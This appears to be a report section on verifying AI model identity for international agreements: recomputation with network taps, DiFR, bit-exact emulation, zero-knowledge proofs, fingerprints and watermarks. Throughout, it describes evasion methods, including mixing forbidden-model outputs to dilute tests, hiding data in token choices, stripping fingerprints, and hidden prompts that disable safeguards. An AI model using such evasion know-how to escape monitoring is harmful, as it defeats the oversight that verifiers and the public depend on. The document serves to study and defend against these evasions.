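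The state commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, so it can't alter only those. It also can't invent a request to explain a suspicious answer, because the taps recorded the requests as they came in. If it says it has lost the traffic, or supplies traffic with the wrong hash, it fails the challenge. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that the state will keep everything the taps have hashed for as long as the agreement requires.

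The secure room contains at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, connected to the outside only through the controlled links. The prover trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. Running a large model needs fast AI chips that are too complicated for anyone to vet fully, so each party uses a small, simple device to control the fast chips. The simple device gives them the recorded input but withholds the recorded output, so a tampered chip can't pass the test by copying it.

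Network taps are ordinary equipment. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. A treaty would need taps that neither side can subvert, and these don't exist yet. Cankaya wants the whole retrofit to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Estimates for some of the parts are well within that target. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the upfront cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world at under 0.01 per cent of the cost of the data centre. The building also needs shielding, because a state could try to bypass the taps by sending results out by radio or through the power lines. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates the materials for this at under 1 per cent of the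 cost of the cluster, but neither estimate includes the secure room.

The design leaves open some hard problems, including how to install the equipment so that both sides trust it, how to find data centres that a state hasn't declared, and what to do after a mismatch. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. But if a state can dismiss any mismatch as a fault, it has less reason to fear detection. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch and decide whether it was caused by error or malice.

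### How many outputs must the verifier check?

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the recorded outputs came from some other model, and that the verifier re-runs *n* outputs chosen at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − *p* of being honest, so the probability that all of them are honest is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The verifier's chance of catching at least one false output is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

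When *p* is small, a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 3/*p* checks. The table also gives the number of checks needed for a 10 per cent chance, which was enough to deter a state that would lose nine times as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating. The last column assumes a data centre that produces a billion outputs a day.

| Share of outputs from another model | Checks for a 10% chance of detection | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | False outputs per day |
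|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 11 | about 300 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | about 105 | about 3,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | about 1,050 | about 30,000 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | about 105,000 | about 3 million | 1,000 |

The number of checks a verifier needs depends on the share of outputs that are false and hardly at all on the total number of outputs. If 0.1 per cent are false, a verifier needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, whether the data centre produces a million outputs or a trillion. If a state cheats at a steady rate, the verifier can spread the checks over a month, at 100 a day, and have the same chance.

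The total number of outputs does affect how much harm could go unnoticed. After 3,000 checks without a mismatch, the verifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.1 per cent of the recorded outputs came from another model. In a data centre that produces a billion outputs a day, almost a million of them could still have come from another model. This may be good enough for a rule against large-scale disinformation, which needs many outputs, but it is much less reassuring for a rule against weapons research, where a state might need only a thousand answers from a forbidden model.

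The arithmetic assumes that the verifier samples at random. If a state could predict which hours the verifier would sample, it could run the forbidden model during the other hours.

The records must also be complete, because the verifier can sample only what the taps have recorded. The sample cannot include answers that leave by an unmonitored cable or anything from chips that the taps don't cover.

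Finally, the formula assumes the comparison always gives the right answer. If a re-run exposes a false output only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many checks. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose 1 per cent of honest outputs fail the comparison. A sample of 3,000 would produce about 30 false alarms, while a state that cheated on 0.1 per cent of outputs would add only about three real detections. The verifier would have trouble telling these from the false alarms.

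### Why the same model gives different answers

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 up to 101.

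A GPU adds up thousands of numbers for each value it calculates. To do this quickly, it splits them into groups, adds up the groups in parallel and combines the subtotals. The grouping depends on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests that the server is processing together, known as the batch size. The batch size changes as users come and go, so the same request can produce slightly different values at different times.

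These differences seldom change which token (a word or part of one) a model writes next, because the best candidate usually leads by a clear margin. But when two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny difference can decide between them, and the rest of the output builds on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) recounts a test by researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They ran the same input through a large Qwen model 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different outputs.

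A verifier who required the two texts to match exactly would therefore accuse many honest operators, but accepting any difference would let a dishonest operator pass off another model's output as rounding error.

### Measuring the disagreement

Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to separate rounding error from a real change. The name DiFR stands for "divergence from reference", and the method relies on how models choose their tokens. At each step, the model gives every possible token *i* a score, *l<sub>i</sub>*. The program that runs the model adds some random noise, *g<sub>i</sub>*, so that answers vary, and picks the token with the highest total,

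*z<sub>i</sub>* = *l<sub>i</sub>* + *T* · *g<sub>i</sub>*,

where *T*, the temperature, controls how much the noise matters. The noise comes from a random-number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. If the verifier knows the seed, it can reproduce the noise exactly. Any remaining disagreement must come from the model's scores or the way the program used them.

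The verifier can feed the recorded text through the declared model in a single pass instead of generating it again, which often processes tokens three to five times as fast. At each position, the verifier works out which token it would have picked and subtracts the recorded token's total from the picked token's total. The difference is zero if the two tokens are the same. Rounding error occasionally produces a small gap when two tokens nearly tie, while a changed model produces more gaps and larger ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with results from honest runs.

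Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each setup. When the operator was honest, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They then compressed the models' weights from 16 bits to 4, as a provider might do to save money. The method detected this within 300 tokens, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Compressing only the model's temporary working data was a subtler change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

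In tests, DiFR also caught a simple form of cheating, in which an operator runs a compressed model and adjusts the temperature to hide the change. This could fool a weaker test that checks only how probable the recorded tokens are on average under the declared model, because the operator can adjust the temperature until that average comes out right. DiFR still detects the change because, once the seed is known, the operator has very few tokens to choose from.

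The method did worse when the operator and the verifier used different hardware. With the 30-billion-weight model on a mixture of GPU types, the standard version couldn't reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and it missed a simulated fault that affected 1 per cent of tokens. Both were detectable within a few thousand tokens when the hardware matched. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps also helped.

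A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The operator records a compressed summary of the model's internal values as it runs, and the verifier compares it with a summary from its own run. These values shift even when the chosen token stays the same. But a matching summary shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, since an operator could generate the text with a different model and run it through the declared one to get a matching summary. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both versions together in critical applications.

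These tests covered compressed models, altered settings and faults. The main gap for a treaty is that they did not cover a model lightly fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. Such a model might choose the same tokens as the original nearly all the time, except on the few subjects where the fine-tuning mattered. The verifier would then have to sample a conversation on one of those subjects to detect the change. DiFR also requires access to the weights, so between rivals it would have to run in the secure room.

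*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) takes a similar approach for companies that pay to use someone else's model. The customer re-runs recorded blocks of the calculation inside a trusted execution environment and accepts results that agree within a numerical tolerance. This doesn't require a secure room, but the customer again has to trust the chip's maker.

### Getting exactly the same numbers

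Tolerances are unnecessary if the verifier can reproduce the rounding errors too. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of the apparent randomness isn't random. Cankaya rented NVIDIA GPUs and ran models from several families, including Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, on standard software without any special settings. Repeated runs gave identical values, down to the last bit, as long as five things stayed the same:

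- the type of GPU
- the software versions
- the weights, in the number format actually used
- the way the operator had split the model across GPUs
- the batch size at each step.

Two A100 GPUs rented from different companies gave the same results. The number of other requests in a batch affected the values, but their content never did. Four of the five conditions normally stay fixed while a server is running, so the operator has to log only the batch size as it goes, which is one whole number per step. (Servers that mix reading and writing in the same step need to log a little more.)

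Developers could already make results independent of batch size, but only with special software, which cut output by about 20 per cent in Thinking Machines Lab's version. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports a much smaller reduction with its own software. Cankaya's method instead lets the rounding vary and records what the rounding depends on.

Some models with weights stored as compressed integers were the exception. The software for these used an operation called atomic addition, in which many parallel processes add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on details such as the chip's temperature and memory traffic, and nobody can reproduce it. One Qwen model gave identical results with one piece of decompression software and varying results with another. An agreement could require operators to avoid the kind whose results vary, which Cankaya says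 has become rare in modern systems for running models.

Cankaya also showed that the verifier doesn't need the same GPU. An emulator, a program that imitates a chip's behaviour, reproduced the calculations on ordinary processors. The emulator needed a model of how each GPU aligns and cuts off digits when it adds, and tables of the slightly inexact results that its circuits give for functions such as square roots. It exactly matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 on one of the two main building blocks of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. On the other, more complex block, it matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared at a length of 4,000 tokens.

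Being able to re-run outputs on a different kind of chip is useful between rivals. Chinese inspectors could use processors made in China to check work done on American GPUs, so they wouldn't have to trust an American chip to reproduce it.

The emulator falls well short of what inspectors would need at a frontier data centre. It covers only NVIDIA chips and can't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Most frontier models use this design. Cankaya did get identical results when re-running several mixture-of-experts models on real GPUs, and expects the emulator to work for them too because they use the same kinds of arithmetic. The experiments also left out training, where atomic additions are more common.

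Re-running an ordinary sample takes little computing. Cankaya considered 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Re-running them would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Three server processors could do the raw arithmetic in a day, although emulation would raise this to 30 or more. By the same reckoning, the 3 million checks needed to detect a rate of one false output in a million would take about 1 per cent of that day's computing. Emulation would then need well over 20,000 processors, so a verifier looking for very rare violations would need AI chips in the secure room.

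### What exactness adds

When the numbers must match exactly, a state cannot attribute a small difference to noise. Any difference means that the state's records were wrong, the equipment failed, or another model produced the output. The verifier still has to rule out a fault, but it does not need a threshold that lets some false outputs through and flags some genuine ones. This makes the formula's assumption of a reliable comparison much more realistic.

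It also makes light fine-tuning easier to catch. The operator can record a hash of the model's internal values near the end of the calculation, and nearly any change to the weights would change the hash, even if every word of the answer stayed the same. The verifier would no longer need to find a conversation where the fine-tuning changed the answer, as it would if the state recorded only the text.

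Exact matching also leaves less room for hidden messages. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) described how an operator could smuggle data out of a monitored building by encoding it in small choices between tokens that look like noise. According to Cankaya, statistical checks can limit how much data gets out this way but can't stop it entirely.

Rounding errors can also reveal work that the state didn't declare. If an operator slipped secret requests into a batch of declared ones, the true batch size would be larger than the recorded one, and the rounding would often show it. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical values, and batch size made no difference when models were reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens. Software like DeepSeek's, which makes results independent of batch size, would hide the extra requests completely. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require operators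 to use software whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to check.

### Proofs that reveal no weights

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a secure room. This cryptographic method lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Here, the prover would run the calculation and prove that the weights behind a published commitment turn a given input into a given output. The verifier would check the proof without seeing the weights.

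The obstacle is the time needed to compute the proofs. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 18 days, and they judged such proofs impractical for production use.

An auditor can do much better, because the text already exists and the model can process all of it in one pass. According to Cankaya, the 803 seconds covered a pass over 2,048 tokens on a single A100. At that rate, one GPU could produce proofs for about 107 such texts a day, and 28 GPUs could cover the 3,000 needed to detect a false share of 0.1 per cent. A model 100 times larger would need about 280 GPUs if proving time kept growing with the square root of model size, as it did in zkLLM's tests. A large data centre could spare that many, though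 nobody has demonstrated such proofs at that scale.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds by giving up some certainty. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks a few random paths from the output back to the input, and the prover opens only the values along them. A single check may miss a false calculation, but repeated checks make detection more likely, so the method suits cases where the prover fears being caught. Anchuri and colleagues tested it on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and all the forgeries they tried failed. But opening a value normally reveals it, so a state would have to decide whether it could tolerate many small disclosures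 about its model.

Rounding also causes trouble for zero-knowledge proofs, which work with whole numbers and so produce slightly different results from a GPU's. The verifier must either accept a statistical match or emulate the GPU inside the proof, and emulation is still an unsolved research problem. Most of these proof systems also require the prover to publish the model's general design, such as its number of layers, which a developer may want to keep secret. Cankaya therefore treats the proofs as a fallback to adopt if they mature, and plans to use the secure room for now.

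### The first pilots

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the project without giving detection rates, but the firm has published results for one component.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether a device behind a tap could hash the traffic on a cable carrying 400 gigabits a second without falling behind. A server with 32 processor cores kept up when packets were at least 1,500 bytes and it used the faster of the hash functions tested. No function kept up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. NVIDIA's specialised network processor, a more compact option, levelled off at about 162 gigabits a second.

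The faster functions use a secret key and are safe only while the prover doesn't know it. But in Cankaya's design, the prover recomputes every hash to check for leaks, so it would need the key. BLAKE3 doesn't have this problem, but it reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

Amodo concludes that a server on every link is unlikely to be acceptable where a scheme has to cover more than 10,000 links, and that some schemes will need purpose-built chips. The firm has not yet decided exactly which parts of the traffic to hash so that the prover can reproduce them later. The prover would also have to store all the traffic or be able to regenerate it, and a full 400-gigabit link carries about 4.3 petabytes a day. This favours taps at the edge of a group of servers, where most of the relevant traffic is text, over taps on the much busier links between GPUs.

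Lucid Computing, a start-up, is working with a government-funded research institute on a testbed where outsiders will try to defeat verification equipment. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the first setup has 16 H100 GPUs in two servers that also do real work. The institute sets the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. This setup identifies the loaded model through chip certificates, but Lucid also intends to build recomputation prototypes for its partners' clusters. Lucid says that the system is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has solved how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

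Lucid's announcement sets out plans and targets but no test results yet. It cites a progress report in which Amodo rated the security of recomputation servers and the safe installation of taps as "not on track", and attack testing of recomputation as not yet started. The sampling arithmetic is sound, but nobody has yet shown that the records and the secure room would withstand a state trying to defeat them.

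## Can fingerprints and watermarks identify a model?

Attestation and recomputation both need equipment that the inspectors trust inside the prover's data centres. Some other methods need little more than a connection to an AI service. Inspectors can compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy of the declared model. If the developer planted secret prompts and responses during training, inspectors can send one of the prompts and check for the planted response. They can also look for a watermark, a signal that the developer deliberately put into the model's weights or the text it produces.

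Researchers designed most of these methods for commercial disputes. Customers who pay for an expensive model want to know they aren't getting a cheap one, and developers want to recognise copies of their own models. Someone who cheats in these disputes is usually trying to save money, whereas a state may spend a great deal to avoid detection.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models generate text partly at random, so two copies of the same model often answer the same question differently. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. Suppose an inspector asks a model to schedule a meeting and offers it three calendar programs, or tools, that do the same job. The inspector sends this request 50 times to a reference copy and 50 times to the suspect service.

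| Tool chosen | Reference copy | Service |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (60%) | 15 (30%) |
| B | 15 (30%) | 20 (40%) |
| C | 5 (10%) | 15 (30%) |

To measure the difference, the inspector squares the gap in each row and adds up the results:

0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.14.

The inspector then pools all 100 choices, shuffles them, deals them into two groups of 50 and measures the difference again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a difference chance alone produces. Here the average difference is about 0.026, and fewer than one shuffle in 100 gives a difference as large as 0.14, so the service probably isn't running the same model in the same way. Testers usually set the threshold at one in 20, so about 5 per cent of honest services will fail.

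*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind with 20 different requests. An earlier method, Model Equality Testing, compares the text of the answers character by character. When its developers tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models, 11 differed from the reference.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares text in another way. The auditor sends 100 ordinary questions to the service, once each, and generates 100 answers to each question with a trusted copy of the declared model. The auditor then uses that copy to score every answer by how unlikely its wording is, and ranks the service's answer against the copy's answers to the same question. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so answers that bunch together in one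 part of it show that something has changed. The questions look like normal traffic, so an operator can't easily spot the test and switch to the declared model.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often their test caught a swap, averaged over operators who replaced anything from none to all of the answers. When the substitute was the same model compressed to 4 bits per weight, the average was 39 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. For 8-bit versions it was 5 to 13 per cent, hardly better than the false-alarm rate. The average was 86 to 90 per cent when the operator had added hidden instructions to ignore the model's safeguards. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 harmful questions and answers after a single pass through the data.

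Those results are encouraging for a treaty, because a compressed model has much the same abilities as the original, while one without safeguards may be dangerous. But the models tested had only 3 billion to 9 billion weights. The auditor also needs the weights, so the test can't be used on a rival's secret models unless it runs in a secure room. Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against an operator who knows exactly how it works.

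### Resellers who sell one model as another

Substitution does seem to happen in the commercial market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Researchers had used these resellers in 187 academic papers, often from countries where the official services are unavailable. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the resellers in depth, with eight models each, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed a fingerprint test. That failure rate describes the three resellers, not the whole market.

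The fingerprint test, LLMmap, sends a model a fixed set of questions and matches its answers to the closest model in a database of known models. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run. One of these resellers was charging OpenAI's full price.

Some of the failures may be test errors. In two cases the closest match was a larger, more expensive model from the same family, which a cheating reseller has little reason to supply. When Zhang and colleagues set up services whose models they knew, LLMmap was right 96 per cent of the time and Model Equality Testing 88 per cent. The two methods agreed in only 74 per cent of comparisons on the resellers.

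An inspector who relied on the fingerprint could also miss abnormal behaviour. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the real model's fingerprint, but they scored about 37 per cent on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service. The resellers may have changed the settings, or they may have substituted another model without LLMmap detecting it.

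### Why hidden instructions cause false alarms

Operators commonly add their own instructions, known as a system prompt, before a user's message. A shop might tell its chatbot to be polite and discuss only the shop's products. The user can't see these instructions, so an auditor who sends the same question to a reference copy leaves them out. The two models then receive different inputs and produce different text, even if their weights are identical. A test that compares text can't distinguish a change of instructions from a change of model.

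Wang and colleagues measured this with five small open models. They left the weights unchanged and added one of three system prompts: a single blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Because the weights were the same, any rejection in the 15 trials was a false alarm. Model Equality Testing raised 10 false alarms (67 per cent) and the rank-based test raised 8 (53 per cent). With only the blank space added, Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models.

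The tool-choice test raised a false alarm in one of the 15 trials, or 7 per cent. A customer-service prompt changes a model's tone but seldom changes which of several equivalent tools it picks, because that preference comes mostly from training. The tool-choice test and the two older tests all distinguished every one of the 630 pairs of different models in a set of 36, so the new test's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. The size of that advantage is uncertain after only 15 trials, and the test's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 30 per cent.

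The problem is common in practice. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 services on OpenRouter and compared the input token count each one reported with their own. In 44 per cent of cases the reported count didn't fit the model's official format, and some of these services were adding hidden prompts. Of the nine services they tested fully, the tool-choice test accepted seven, the rank-based test two and Model Equality Testing one, but nobody outside the companies knows which verdicts were right.

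A test that is unaffected by the system prompt has an advantage only if the agreement is about weights. An operator could leave the weights unchanged and add instructions that make the model stop being cautious, and a test that doesn't detect harmless instructions might not detect those either. The rank-based test is more likely to detect them but will also wrongly flag many honest operators. Inspectors could run both tests and ask the operator to disclose its system prompt when the results differ.

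### Hiding a forbidden model among honest answers

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well these tests work when an operator tries to evade them. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a compressed version, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell entirely different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. Model Equality Testing could detect compression in a model with 70 billion weights if every answer came from the compressed version. When only a fifth of the answers did, its detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, the same rate at which it wrongly flags honest services.

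Asking the model its name was even less useful, since an operator can instruct it to give a different one. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each token gave a stronger signal, but many services don't reveal them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method works reliably against a determined adversary. A later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls such methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends trusted execution environments. These are less secure when the suspected operator controls the building that houses the hardware.

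The calendar example shows why mixing hides a forbidden model so effectively. Suppose the percentages in the table are the two models' true answer rates, and the operator sends only a share *s* of requests to the forbidden model. Every gap in the table shrinks to *s* times its size, so the total difference shrinks to *s*² × 0.14. If half the requests go to the forbidden model, the difference is 0.035, close to what chance produced. If a tenth do, it is 0.0014, which chance variation hides completely. To detect the forbidden model, the inspector needs about 1/*s*² times as many questions, or 10,000 times as many when the share is 1 per cent. A test that sensitive would also react to trivial differences in number format or instructions.

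Recomputation has much less trouble with mixing because it checks answers one at a time, so about 300 checks are usually enough when the share is 1 per cent.

Wang and colleagues found that a cheaper model could pass their test once the genuine model handled 40 to 50 per cent of requests. They point out that this limits how much money a dishonest company can save. The same limit offers little protection in an agreement between states, because weapons research might need very few answers from a forbidden model.

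Wang and colleagues propose keeping some test questions private and replacing them often, because an operator might recognise the questions and send them all to the genuine model. In one trial they fine-tuned a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices. The small model passed the test on the questions used in fine-tuning but failed on new ones.

### The same model, or a descendant?

So far the question has been whether a service runs exactly model X. An agreement on stolen, copied or openly released weights would also raise the question of whether a model descends from model X. Hashes can't show this, because even brief fine-tuning of stolen weights gives the model a new hash. A test of descent, or lineage, should give the same result before and after fine-tuning, whereas a test of exact identity should detect the change.

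A developer can also copy a model without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The student may acquire many of the teacher's abilities, but none of its weights come from the teacher. A treaty would have to specify which kinds of copying it covers.

| What someone does with model X | Exactly model X? | Weights descend from X? | Trained on X's answers? |
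|---|---|---|---|
| Converts it to another number format | No, though it may behave almost identically | Yes | No |
| Fine-tunes it on other data | No | Yes | No |
| Merges its weights with another model's | No | Partly | No |
| Distils it into a new model | No | No | Yes |

Disputes of this kind have occurred. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions Llama3-V, whose developers withdrew it in 2024 after outsiders used fingerprinting to show that it derived from another team's model. In the same year, an anonymous user published an internal model that a company had shared privately with early customers.

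Similar answers are poor evidence that one model was copied from another. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that two independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Many lineage tests still rely on a similarity threshold chosen by experience. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises these tests for offering no statistical guarantee.

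Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that does control its false alarms. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, and the trained model tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to texts used late in training than to earlier ones. The tester checks whether the suspect model shows this pattern on a sample of the original model's training texts. A model from a separate training run shouldn't show it, even if its developer used the same texts, because they would have come in a different order.

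They tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. For all but six, an unrelated model would have had at most a one in 100 million chance of showing so strong a pattern. Fine-tuning had made three of the models with the weakest results much worse at predicting ordinary text, so for them, escaping the test meant losing capability. The results also suggested that the developers of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model, had trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation.

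The pattern is faint, so the tester needs about 100,000 tokens for one family of models and 5 million for others. A tester who cannot query the suspect model and has only its published text needs either several hundred thousand tokens or the resources to repeat part of the original training. The owner also has to disclose some of the training data and its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only an uncontroversial part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

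A verifier that can examine the suspect model's weights can use a more direct method. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a score, calculated from the weights alone, that separated a model's fine-tuned, compressed and trimmed descendants from models that were distilled or trained independently. The score shows that two models are related but not which came first. This comparison would also need a secure room if the parties were rivals.

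### Secret prompts and responses

A developer can plant a fingerprint in its model in case the model is stolen. During training, it teaches the model to give an odd response to a particular prompt and keeps the pair secret. If a suspect service later gives the same response to that prompt, it is probably running a copy. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) gives two examples of earlier schemes. One uses eight prompts of random characters, all with the same random response. The other uses 1,024 everyday questions with slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany.

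Many pairs are useful because each check reveals a prompt to the operator, who can then block it. According to *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), extra pairs also lower the rate of false alarms and make the fingerprint more likely to survive fine-tuning.

Two papers from January 2026 tested versions of the scheme with eight random prompts and got conflicting results on how well it survives changes to the model. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that it became unreliable after fine-tuning and disappeared quickly when the model was merged with another. *DNF* (2026) reports that it survived fine-tuning every time and held up well under merging. The two used different training data, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both found that a second scheme, with more natural prompts, disappeared entirely after fine-tuning.

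Newer schemes do better in their designers' own tests. The fingerprint in *KinGuard*, which is knowledge spread through the model instead of isolated pairs, survived nearly every merge. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports detecting its fingerprint in 57 of 57 cases after various changes to three models. A distilled student could also inherit this fingerprint if its training data overlapped a little with the subject area in which the developer had planted it. The check for false alarms covered only three unmarked models.

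These experiments mostly simulate someone who modifies a model for ordinary reasons. Nasery and colleagues studied a hostile operator instead and defeated ten recent schemes, nearly always with complete success and little loss of quality for ordinary users. A fingerprint may therefore catch a careless copier, but its absence doesn't rule out copying by a careful one.

Planted prompts are even less suitable for checking a state's own declared model. The method works only if the party being checked doesn't know the planted prompts and responses. The state's developers would have to plant these pairs or let inspectors do it, and either way they could teach the same pairs to a forbidden model.

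### Watermarks in text and in weights

A common text watermark divides the vocabulary into two lists, green and red, and makes the model slightly favour green tokens. A secret key and the previous few tokens determine the lists, so they change at every step and readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, and a text of the same length with 130 almost certainly has the watermark.

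The program that runs the model adds this watermark, so someone who steals the weights can leave it out. An operator can also add the same watermark to the output of a different model. Finding the watermark therefore shows that the text came from someone who was using the key, but not which weights produced it.

Developers who release their weights need a watermark in the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that such watermarks survived compression and trimming, which aim to preserve a model's behaviour, but did not survive fine-tuning. Later work has improved durability a little. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a watermark that remained easier to detect than an earlier design after the model was merged with others. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after fine-tuning on instructions, a watermark can remain strong in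 general text but fade from the model's answers to instructions, which are what most users see.

Text watermarks have one unexpected use. If a developer trains a student on watermarked answers, the student acquires a weak preference for the same green tokens. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, test for this by giving the student *n* pieces of text and measuring the share *g* of next tokens that are green. If γ is the share expected by chance, the probability that an unrelated model would score at least *g* is no more than

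e<sup>−2*n*(*g* − γ)²</sup>.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student picks a green token in 55 per cent of 1,000 tests. The formula gives a probability of at most 0.7 per cent. With 2,000 tests at the same rate, it would be at most 0.005 per cent, so more tests can make up for a weak signal.

Strengthening the watermark's signal makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduced this loss of quality by favouring the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn. On a set of school mathematics problems, with the teacher equally accurate in both cases, the probability of a chance result was 9 per cent with the ordinary watermark and 1 per cent with theirs. That might be enough for a company to investigate a competitor, but it is weak evidence for accusing a government.

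### When the accuser might be lying

The United States and China are already in dispute over the copying of AI models. In September 2026, American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes how the companies allegedly gained access through proxies, resellers and shared subscriptions. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

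A neutral body settling such a dispute would have to consider that the accuser might cheat. *iSeal* (2025) points out that if a fingerprint consists only of a model's natural features, anyone with the weights can measure those features and claim to own the model. A planted secret is better evidence, because only the party that trained the model should know it. *SELF* (2025) examined another way to cheat, which is to fine-tune a model until its fingerprint resembles that of an unrelated one. When this was tried against the paper's own weight-based fingerprint, it badly damaged the model and brought the fingerprints only slightly closer.

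A simpler way to abuse statistical evidence is to choose the key after seeing the results. If a watermark test has a 1 per cent chance of implicating an innocent model, an accuser who tried 100 keys would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that implicated it. The accuser could then claim to have used that key all along. The test based on training order has the same weakness, since an accuser could question the suspect model first and then invent an order to fit its answers.

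Developers can remedy this by publishing a commitment to their keys, planted prompts and training order before anyone else has access to the model. The neutral body could then confirm that the accuser had not chosen the evidence afterwards. Dated commitments to the weights would also help show which of two related models came first, though a thief might register a stolen model before its owner.

### What inspectors could do with a suspicious result

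In a treaty, the best use of these methods is to justify a request for an inspection. Wang and colleagues' test takes 1,000 questions and typically costs less than a dollar. Inspectors without the weights could record a declared model's tool choices when they first test it, then put the same questions to the public service three months later. They would need to keep the questions secret from the state during the first test, or the operator could prepare for them.

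How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how common cheating is. Suppose one service in 100 runs a forbidden model, and a test catches every such case but also flags 7 per cent of honest services. Among 100 services, it will raise about eight alarms, of which only one is real. Checking those eight is far less work than inspecting all 100, but a government that treated each alarm as a violation would usually be wrong. Repeating the test doesn't help much if a hidden system prompt caused the false alarm, because the prompt will still be there.

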